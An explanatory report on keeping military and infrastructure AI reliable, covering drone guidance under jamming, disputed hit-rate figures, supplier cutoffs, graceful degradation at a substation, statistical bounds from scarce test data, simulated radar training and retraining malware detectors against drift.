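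### Flying without a pilot or a satellite signal

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise on the same frequency. It can block a pilot's commands to a drone, the video coming back, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Spoofing replaces those satellite signals with false ones, so the drone calculates the wrong position. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable targets with portable jammers that reach 200–300 metres, and use larger installations to cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones, and a hill can block the link between pilot and drone even without jamming.

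The simplest response to lost signals is to keep flying on the same course. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance kit, can hold a drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, but small errors build up over distance. CSIS describes a jamming belt 60 kilometres wide along Russia's border. A drone flying straight across it with a heading error of one degree would end up about a kilometre off course.

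Terrain matching corrects such errors. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the drone's camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and the onboard computer matches these features to stored satellite pictures to work out where the drone is. The method needs a clear view of ground that still resembles the stored pictures, so snow or low cloud could make it fail. The Kyiv Independent describes a Ukrainian demonstration in which light rain blurred the camera of a drone following reference pictures to its target. The drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

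In last-stage visual guidance, often called last-mile targeting, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the video still works, and the drone steers itself over the final stretch. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away can cross a 300-metre jamming zone without the pilot, which takes about 11 seconds at 100 km/h. Simple versions track a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow. Newer ones try to recognise the truck.

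Visual guidance is one of several ways to counter jamming. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Better receivers help as well. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) cites researchers who credit the bombs' improved accuracy to upgraded satellite-navigation equipment.

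### How good is the 80% hit rate?

CSIS reports the best-known figures, in which the strike success rate rises from 10–20% to 70–80% with autonomous navigation. Bondar got these figures from interviews, and people at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Developers cited in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) also claimed a hit rate of about 80%, but a National Guard drone commander reported mixed results.

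| Account | Without guidance | With guidance | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company interviewees |
| Euromaidan Press | not given | 80% | Developers |
| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Founder of The Fourth Law, citing early results from one brigade |

These accounts are not fully independent. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, which sells the guidance modules, was one of Bondar's interviewees. Bondar later told the Kyiv Independent that marketing probably drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

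The gain from guidance also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots hit their targets 30–50% of the time without guidance. A rise to 70–80% would roughly double their hit rate, but at least triple an average pilot's. If the best units received the new drones first, some of the reported gain came from the pilots.

A further difficulty is which drones to count. The overall hit rate has two parts:

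hit rate = *a* × *h*

Here *a* is the share of launched drones that get close enough to lock on, and *h* is the share of those that then hit. Last-stage guidance mainly improves *h*. According to the Forbes report, jamming brought down at least half of small attack drones before they reached their targets. If all those losses happened before lock-on, even perfect guidance could not raise the hit rate above 50%. A rate of 80% is possible only if most of the losses used to happen in the last few hundred metres, or if the rate counts only drones that locked on. We can't tell from the published figures whether either condition holds.

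*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's chief executive who said that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones could lose contact soon after launch. Another manufacturer, who had tested machine vision for almost two years, called the technology "raw" because it had trouble following moving targets and the cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS, by contrast, gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat. ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army was using AI drones at scale.

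That conclusion is now out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports large-scale use of AI guidance in small drones from 2025 and in mid-range drones from 2026, and considers the jamming problem largely solved. Such wide adoption is good evidence that guidance helps, but it does not confirm the 80% figure, and the defence ministry's 2026 account gives no hit rates. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones in a test cut their own link, searched for targets and struck without human input. Kyiv has not confirmed this claim.

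### Practising under jamming

A controlled trial could settle much of this by launching drones with and without guidance at the same targets through the same jamming and counting every launch, but few companies have anywhere to run one. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025, organised by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces. Five companies brought drones and radios, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to hold targets or follow routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because their products were immature.

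DIU has since set up a group to find out what stops companies from testing this way. One obstacle is that a test needs approval under the rules of the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator, because jamming can affect nearby aircraft and telephones.

Products designed without such tests can fail badly. Skydio, an American manufacturer, built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated it in Ukraine, although it may have met every requirement.

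### When a supplier cuts the service

A link can also fail because the company that runs it switches it off. In January 2026, Russian forces fitted large numbers of drones with terminals for Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service. According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the terminals let cheap plywood-and-foam drones with a usual range of about 30 kilometres strike up to 100 kilometres behind the front. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. Three weeks later, ISW judged that the block was already weakening the long-range strikes but would probably not stop attacks closer to the front. Russian forces were turning to substitutes, such as drones that relay one another's signals.

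Ukraine had a similar problem in October 2026, when Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose its connection at speeds above 160 km/h. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) cites Ukrainian reports of drones stopping in mid-flight and falling. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes the speed limit to a White House request, but a Telegraph report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) attributes it to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk.

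The loss affected the fast interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian jet-powered drones. Even so, the share of jet-powered drones that Ukraine intercepted fell only from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October, so the share that got through rose by about an eighth. Ukraine could also use gun turrets and F-16 fighters, but the fighters' missiles are scarce and the extra flights mean more maintenance. An interception rate alone does not show how long a defence can maintain that rate.

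Dependence on an AI supplier creates the same kind of risk. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and an appeals court upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security concern. A California court had ruled against a parallel designation in August.

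A military unit can lose a model that works well because of a contract dispute or a court ruling. Switching to another supplier's model restores the service, but the existing test results are evidence only about the old model. Military AI can also depend on outside suppliers for hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian drone autonomy still relies on Western computing components, despite sanctions.

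### A substation on its own

Infrastructure faces the same shortages, but they develop more slowly. At a hypothetical remote substation, sensors measure a transformer's temperature and the gases dissolved in its oil, and a cloud model checks the readings for early signs of failure. If a storm cuts both the data line and the mains supply, the protective relays that disconnect faulty equipment still work because they do not depend on the cloud, but the early warnings stop.

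The worst design would leave the last result, "normal", on the control-room screen after monitoring had stopped, so operators would think the transformer was still healthy. Every reading therefore needs a time stamp, and the display should change visibly when the data are too old.

An edge device can take over, but it has to run on a battery. With 500 watt-hours, a computer that draws 25 watts lasts 20 hours, and one that draws 5 watts lasts 100. If a repair crew needs three days to reach the site, a smaller model on the 5-watt computer is the better choice even if it misses more faults, because the larger model would be off for most of the outage.

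### Specifying how a system may get worse

Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually and visibly, with no sudden or silent failure. To make that testable, the operator can list the levels of resources the system may face and set a minimum for each. For the substation, an invented specification might look like this:

| Resources | What runs | Faults found at least 12 hours ahead | Must last |
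|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power and data link | Cloud model | At least 95% | Indefinitely |
| Mains power, no link | Full edge model | At least 85% | 30 days |
| Battery, no link | Small edge model | At least 70% | 72 hours |
| Battery nearly empty | Fixed temperature and gas limits | No claim | 24 hours |

In the last row, ordinary alarms are the fallback, a simpler procedure that takes over when the AI cannot run. The specification also needs a limit on false alarms at every level, because a detector that flags everything would meet every minimum.

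Testers then force each level. They unplug the link, run the battery down, heat the cabinet and measure performance on the actual device. They also have to combine shortages. Three link states (full, slow or absent), two power sources and two temperatures make 12 combinations, few enough to test them all. The changes between levels need their own tests. A link that drops in and out every few seconds may keep restarting the model, and a link that returns after two days may flood the control room with old alarms.

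As with the painted vehicles, an average over the levels would hide the weakest one, and an intruder who can cut the line and the power can choose when the substation runs on the small model. The red team should therefore attack the small model at least as hard as the cloud model, with full knowledge of how it works. If the small model fails, the operator can improve it, make the cloud link harder to cut, or limit what the system may do at that level, for example by letting it raise alarms but not adjust equipment.

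## How much evidence does a reliability claim need when data are scarce?

Every level in a specification like the substation's needs its own tests and training examples. Armies and utilities are short of data for both. An army may have only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle, all from similar angles. Governments keep such pictures secret, and utilities treat fault records as commercially sensitive. A well-run plant can also go for years without an attack or a serious fault, so its records contain plenty of normal operation and hardly any of the events a detector should find.

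Live trials are scarce too. The 412th Test Wing, which tests aircraft, weapons and software for the US Air Force, flies just over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says range safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing.

### Borrowing data

Transfer learning starts from a model trained on a large dataset and continues training it on a small one. It works to the extent that the two datasets share useful features. For radar images of vehicles, the largest public source is *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), with 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in five scenes. The vehicles are civilian, but a developer could train a model on them first and then adapt it to a few military ones.

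A model may rely on the wrong features. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports a test on ATRNet-STAR radar pictures with the vehicles removed. Accuracy was still 63.3%, against about 2.5% for guessing among 40 types, because the ground around a vehicle indicated its type. When the test pictures came from a different scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. A model pretrained on large collections of radar pictures relied on the background more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it did not solve the problem of changed scenes.

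Few-shot learning adds a new class, such as a new type of vehicle, from a handful of examples. In one common method, a pretrained model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the developer averages the lists for perhaps five pictures of the vehicle. The program then gives an unknown picture the label of the nearest average. If all five pictures show the vehicle on snow, the average partly reflects the snow.

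Federated learning lets organisations that cannot share their records train a model together. Each utility trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the result. The parameters can still reveal something about the records, and an intruder at one utility can poison everyone's model by sending false parameters. If none of the utilities has recorded an attack, the shared model also has no examples of one in its training data.

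### Training on simulated radar pictures

Developers can also simulate the missing data. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received along the path of an aircraft or satellite into an image. A vehicle's SAR image changes with the viewing angle, the ground and the position of the turret, so nobody can measure every combination. SAR is a good test case for simulation because researchers can check simulated images against measured ones.

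The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), it has about 1,300 pairs of simulated and measured images in ten classes, and the ground is more uniform in the simulated images. Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers on the simulated images alone and reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues consider that set-up too favourable in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025). SAMPLE's makers matched the simulations closely to the measured vehicles, and the images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle. In a slightly less favourable set-up, accuracy fell to 66%.

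Their own experiment is closer to what an army would face. They downloaded one 3D model for each of ten vehicle types and did not adjust it to fit the test vehicles. Two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, produced radar pictures from every half-degree around each vehicle at three heights. MOCEM searches the 3D model for shapes that dominate a radar echo, such as plates and corners, while Salsa traces rays as they bounce. During training, the program randomly varied the noise, resolution and background so that the classifier could not depend on them. They tested the classifier on measured radar pictures from MSTAR, a public dataset from the 1990s.

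In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with different simulated ground, because radar waves also bounce between a vehicle and the ground.

| Experiment | Simulated training pictures | Accuracy on measured pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | MOCEM | 80.6% |
| 2025 | Salsa | 86.4% |
| 2025 | Both simulators | 87.9% |
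| 2026 | Salsa, no bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| 2026 | Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| 2026 | Salsa, one kind of rough ground (nine tried) | 82.3–86.4% |
| 2026 | Salsa, all nine kinds mixed | 86.5% |

Leaving out the bounces lowered the classifier's score by 8.5 points compared with the best-performing simulated ground. Adding detail elsewhere did not help. With 100 times as many rays, Salsa took about 7 hours instead of 7 minutes to produce 21,600 pictures, and the classifier did no better.

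Training on a mixture of the nine grounds barely beat training on the best single one, but a developer can use the mixture without the measured pictures needed to identify the best ground. The MSTAR vehicles apparently all stood in the same field, so we cannot tell from this test whether the mixture helps on other terrain. On simulated test pictures, classifiers trained on one kind of ground lost about 3.7 points when the ground changed, and training on the mixture largely prevented that loss.

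The 2025 experiment also included a blind trial, with a different radar and different targets, in which the team never saw the test pictures. The results were similar, which is reassuring because developers who can see their test scores may unintentionally tune a simulator to them. Camus and colleagues conclude that scarce measured pictures are more useful for adjusting the simulation and checking the classifier than for training.

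Simulated data therefore help most when the simulator reproduces the effects that distinguish the classes and the developer varies whatever the enemy or the weather may change. The 2026 simulations did not yet include turned turrets or removable fuel tanks. A metal cage over a turret would presumably change the echo too, but developers can simulate one only if they think of it.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

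Simulation can produce 21,600 training pictures in minutes, but someone still has to show that the finished system works. Let *f* be the unknown failure rate. If trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any *f* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. This gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

upper bound on *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

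The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Upper bound wanted | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A bound of 0.1% would take more than a year and a half of the 412th Test Wing's test missions, without a single failure.

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they planned 299 trials but extended the test to 473 after a single failure to give the system a second chance, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

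The formula also requires independent trials, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that dependent trials provide less evidence. For example, if 300 pictures come from 30 flights, with ten pictures per flight, the pictures from each flight share the same weather and light. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per flight and *r* is the correlation between trials on the same flight. If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 pictures provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

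Suppose that the 300 trials are independent, all succeed, and cover 30 conditions evenly. Each condition has then had ten trials, which is only enough to bound its failure rate at about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.) A system that fails 26% of the time in one condition and never in the other 29 has an average failure rate of 0.87%, so it can satisfy the 1% claim even though an opponent who can choose the condition can make it fail 26% of the time.

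Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in one condition takes 299 trials without a failure, so 30 conditions take 30 × 299 = 8,970 trials. Having 95% confidence that all 30 bounds hold at once takes about 19,000 trials, using a simple correction for multiple comparisons. Even then, the result covers only the 30 conditions tested.

### What testing alone cannot show

Some systems need far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies around the clock would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

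Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure rates of six experimental programs, measured as programmers removed one bug after another. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults causing frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. After the 40th failure of one command-and-control system, the total time spent testing was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After the 130th failure, the ratio was 70.

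They also calculated what a clean record is worth to someone with no other knowledge of the system. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

*t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also says that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

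Many AI systems do not need such figures. For a drone's target detector, a 5% bound on missed vehicles may be enough, and 59 failure-free trials in each condition would provide it. A model that can open the gates of a dam needs a much lower bound. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini rejected a single numerical limit for all systems, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the main doubt had become whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers could be trusted.

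### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor can reduce the number of trials needed by using what they already know. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor states how likely each failure rate seems before the test, then updates those beliefs with the results.

Suppose a developer's eight earlier detectors each failed in at most 0.1% of uses. For such records, Littlewood and Strigini use the formula (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + 2), which gives a 90% chance that the ninth will do as well. The formula does not determine how that 90% is spread over failure rates between 0 and 0.1%, or how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by taking the least favourable answer from all the sets of beliefs that fit the stated evidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives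 such worst cases for the chance of future failure-free operation.

If the claim is that the ninth detector fails at most 1% of the time, the least favourable beliefs put the whole 90% at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

0.9 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 trials, compared with 299 in the ordinary test. An assessor who started at 50% instead of 90% would need 326, so weak earlier evidence used conservatively saves nothing. (The two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing, but the comparison shows how much work the starting belief does.)

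The saving depends on the ninth detector being similar to the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It also depends on good records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. An army's strike log might have the same defect if it records only that a mission failed.

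The method also assumes stable conditions of use, which an adaptive attacker can change. The eight earlier detectors may have done well because no opponent had yet studied them. If so, their record is good evidence of how detectors perform with weather and worn cameras, but almost no evidence of how they perform against new paint.

### Checking a simulator against live trials

Simulated trials cost little to run, and the Department of Defense (2025) recommends extensive simulation alongside adversarial testing for autonomous systems. But a system may succeed in a million simulated trials only because the simulation is too easy.

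Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same scene:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 85% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulated success rate is 15 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

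The researchers tried this with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials. Where simulated and real scores were moderately or strongly correlated, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25% or slightly more. In a set-up with almost no correlation, it gave no reduction, however many simulations they added. Saving a quarter of the trials is useful, but a test that needs 299 would still need about 224.

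*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pass mark for simulators. In its invented example, a self-driving car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The confidence is only 83%, rising to 91% after twice as many runs, so the simulator fails. An improved version, with 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, passes. Running 50,000 scenarios on that version then gives an estimated near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

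That range is much narrower than the evidence about real roads justifies, because it covers only chance variation within the simulator. The simulator itself may be off by up to 2 percentage points. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5%.

Zhao and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. If failures are rare, a small live sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them can pass. The simulated and live failure rates can also match even when the failures occur in quite different situations.

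Paired trials on ordinary vehicles measure the simulator's error only for ordinary vehicles, and the error may be much larger for one that an attacker has painted or caged. Badithela and colleagues' method also assumes that scenes are chosen at random, which may not hold when an attacker can influence them, and it bounds only the average score. To cover an attack, testers need live trials of that attack, such as the test in which Shrestha and colleagues compared photographs of printed decals with their simulator.

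### Looking for failures

Testers can also concentrate on conditions that seem likely to cause failures instead of sampling at random. To turn the results into an overall failure rate, they have to weight each condition's results by how often that condition occurs in use.

Zhao and colleagues show that neither spreading trials evenly across conditions nor sampling conditions as they occur in use always finds more faults. Suppose a fault appears in only one of 30 conditions, and testers have 300 trials. Spreading them evenly puts ten trials in that condition. Sampling by use puts only about three there if the condition makes up 1% of use. If it makes up 20%, sampling by use puts about 60 there and is the better choice.

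For very rare failures, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) suggests subset simulation, which estimates the probability of failure in stages. In a simulator, testers might run 1,000 flights, keep the 100 that came closest to a crash, and generate 1,000 variations of those. Each stage reaches events about ten times rarer, so six stages can reach failures that occur once in a million flights. The method needs a score for how close each flight came to failing. Differences between the simulator and the real system also introduce error into the estimate, and that error is difficult to calculate.

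An adaptive attacker changes how often each condition occurs. A fault that would appear on average once in 5,000 years of operation may soon cause a failure if an opponent can create the triggering condition on purpose. Zhao and colleagues warn against spending effort on such "5,000-year bugs", since fixing them hardly improves ordinary reliability. That advice is sound for a system that only chance can disturb.

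Tests that search for failures are therefore better suited to assessing attacks than random tests, but finding no failures does not provide a 3/*n* bound. The trials are not random draws, so 300 failed attacks by one red team do not limit the success rate of another team with a better idea. The result is evidence about attackers with similar skills, knowledge and time.

### Claiming less

An owner who cannot get more evidence can make a narrower claim. In the 2025 radar experiment, the classifier mistook 20.4% of T-72 tanks for T-62s, an older, similar design. If users only need to know that a vehicle is a main battle tank, the two types can be counted as one, and accuracy rises from 87.9% to 92.1% with no further training or testing.

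Dropping conditions has a similar effect. If the owner limits the system to 10 of the 30 conditions, 300 failure-free trials provide 30 per condition, and the bound in each falls from about 26% to 9.5%. A 9.5% bound is still a modest claim, and the system is available less often. The owner can also start with a less demanding use, as Littlewood and Strigini suggested, and openly acknowledge that accepting the remaining uncertainty is a decision about risk. For example, a pump controller might spend its first year recommending settings that an operator has to approve.

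A narrower claim is useful only if someone can tell when it no longer applies. Operators can check for darkness or snow, but they may not recognise a condition an opponent has designed to look normal, such as Erba and colleagues' falsified sensor readings. An opponent can also push the system out of its tested conditions, for instance with smoke or jamming. If the system then has to shut down, the opponent has disabled it without making it give a wrong answer.

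## How is a system kept reliable as the threat changes?

Test results show how a system performed on the day of the test. A detector that missed 2% of vehicles in June may miss far more in December because snow has fallen or the enemy has repainted its trucks. To keep the detector reliable, its owner has to notice the change, update the model and deploy it before the next change arrives. The update also has to preserve what already worked.

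### Weather does not study the model

Natural drift comes from weather, new equipment or changing demand. It can be severe, and on the SWaT water testbed it led to a large number of false alarms. But it is not aimed at a model's weaknesses, and much of it recurs, so a developer who has collected pictures of trucks in snow can use them again next winter.

An opponent looks for changes that make the model perform worse, and looks again after each update to the model. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware (software written to damage or break into computers), cites research showing that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner detects it. New malware may therefore reach its first victim already tested against many detectors.

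Retraining on last month's data is usually safe after a change of season, but if an opponent caused the change, they may have influenced that data too. It is often hard to tell which has happened, though comparing readings from several sources can help. A heat wave raises water demand in neighbouring districts as well, and the increase shows on meters that an intruder cannot reach. A change that appears only in one controller's readings is more suspicious.

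### Why the alarm comes late

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's answers with the truth and count the errors. Suppose a vehicle detector normally misses 5% of vehicles. Analysts check 100 vehicles at a time and raise an alarm if the detector missed ten or more. If nothing has changed, about 3% of batches cause a false alarm. If the miss rate has doubled to 10%, only 55% of batches trigger the alarm. A jump in the miss rate to 60% would be obvious after a handful of vehicles.

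The delay comes mostly from checking whether the system was right. A technician has to open the pump, or an analyst has to go through the footage. If analysts can confirm five vehicles a day, a batch of 100 takes 20 days. A truck that the detector missed is recorded only if something else found it, so an army that checks only the targets its detector reported will learn about false alarms but hardly anything about misses.

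Other methods need no labels. They compare recent inputs, or the model's scores, with a reference set from a time when the model worked. One common measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), calculates how much two sets of samples differ across many features at once. Such methods can detect a change within hours, but they don't show whether the model has become less accurate. Snow alters every picture but may not affect accuracy much. If painted trucks appear in 2% of pictures, the pictures as a whole barely change, but the detector misses the trucks. Erba and colleagues' falsified sensor readings would be even harder to notice, because the attacker designed them to resemble normal operation.

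Slow changes are also hard to detect because, if engineers keep updating the reference set, it shifts along with the data. A patient attacker beat Hoque and colleagues' forecast test this way. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but ordinary changes in season and equipment then keep setting off the alarm.

### How fast malware detectors age

Malware detection is the best-measured case, because researchers have large collections of dated samples. *McNdroid* (2026), an Android malware benchmark, contains 858,859 samples and 1,354 malware families. It evaluates models on samples that are newer than the ones they were trained on.

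In earlier experiments, researchers often ignored the dates of the apps they used to train and test malware detectors. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that this was one reason for published F1 scores as high as 0.99. If researchers shuffle old and new apps before dividing them into training and test sets, a detector can train on a 2016 version of some malware and then be tested on the 2014 version, whereas a detector in use can't train on future malware. Shuffling also puts close relatives of the test samples in the training set, as in Hoque and colleagues' network data.

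Pendlebury and colleagues identified an unrealistic share of malware in the data as a second source of inflated scores. A hypothetical detector that finds 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.94 if half the test apps are malware. If only 1% are malware, its score falls to 0.62, because false alarms outnumber the malware it finds. *TESSERACT* set rules for both the dates and the share of malware in the data, and applied them to three published detectors and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

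Two papers show how much detectors' performance drops when they are trained on older data and tested on newer data. *Moirae* (2026) trained existing detectors on apps from 2011–2016 and tested them on apps from later years. *MARD* (2026) ran one of the same detectors, CL-Malware, and updated it through active learning, in which experts label a selection of new samples for retraining.

| Detector | Source | Measure | 2017 | 2021 |
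|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-Malware, trained on 2011–2016 apps | *Moirae* | Accuracy | 92.46% | 61.50% |
| DroidEvolver, trained on 2011–2016 apps | *Moirae* | F1 | 91.71% | 60.23% |
| CL-Malware, with updates | *MARD* | F1 | about 90% | 71.01% |

With updates, CL-Malware's score stayed at about 90% until 2019 but then fell. Its accuracy in 2021 was 71.43%, about ten points higher than the accuracy reported in *Moirae*. This suggests that updating helps, but the comparison is rough because the papers may have used different samples. The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) also found that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

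Both 2026 papers propose AI agents that examine what an app does, and their performance declined less over time. *Moirae*'s accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, and *MARD*'s F1 score stayed above 84%. These figures may overstate how well the agents work. If the agents run on language models trained on text from after 2021, those models may already contain information about the test malware, which would again mix old and new data in a less visible way. *Moirae*'s accuracy was also about 90.7% in 2021, but it found only about 77% of that year's malware.

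The clearest evidence for retraining comes from *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), which reports 400 experiments. The model was never retrained in 80 experiments, was retrained periodically in another 80, and was retrained only when one of three drift detectors, including MMD, raised an alarm in the remaining 240. Retraining after an alarm was far more accurate than never retraining and slightly less accurate than periodic retraining. That small loss may be acceptable to an owner with little computing power.

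Labelling data costs more than computing. According to *CITADEL* (2025), sustained labelling is impractical at the scale of Android malware. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combined active learning with methods that also learn from unlabelled samples. On Android and Windows malware, the combination performed about as well as full retraining and cut labelling costs by up to 90%. The savings may be smaller for an army that has few images to begin with.

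### A race between changes and updates

A simple model shows what a faster update is worth. Suppose the opponent changes something every *T* days, and the owner needs *L* days to notice the change, retrain the model and install the new version. The detector misses a share *m1* of vehicles during those *L* days and the usual share *m0* for the rest of the cycle. For *L* below *T*, the average is

average miss rate = *m0* + (*m1* − *m0*) × *L*/*T*

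In this example, an opponent changes the paint on its vehicles every 60 days, and the detector then misses 60% of them until the update arrives. The table compares two ordinary miss rates.

| Update time *L* | Average miss rate if *m0* is 5% | Average miss rate if *m0* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 10 days | 14.2% | 10.8% |
| 20 days | 23.3% | 20.7% |
| 40 days | 41.7% | 40.3% |

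For a detector with an ordinary miss rate of 5% and an update time of 20 days, cutting the update time to 10 days helps more than cutting the ordinary miss rate to 1%. If the update takes 60 days or longer, it always arrives after the opponent has changed tactics again, and the detector's miss rate stays at 60%.

The model assumes that every update works completely, although CL-Malware's decline suggests otherwise. It also assumes that all vehicles get the new paint on the same day and that *T* stays fixed, but a quick update may push the opponent to change sooner or to give up on paint. The average also understates the danger from an opponent who saves a major attack for the days before the update, when the miss rate is still 60%.

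### Teaching undersea drones about new mines

The US Navy has tried to shorten *L* with Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which it runs with the Defense Innovation Unit. Underwater drones search the seabed with sonar, and AI models distinguish mines from harmless objects such as fish traps. In a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, the unit's Alex Campbell said the models have to cope with different seabeds and with an adversary's changing tactics.

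Putting a new model on the drones used to take six months, partly because crews had to take them out of the water. The Navy can now send an update when a drone surfaces. According to the trade news site ExecutiveBiz, AMMO's tools cut model update time by 97% in an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a drop from six months to a few days, which is consistent with that figure.

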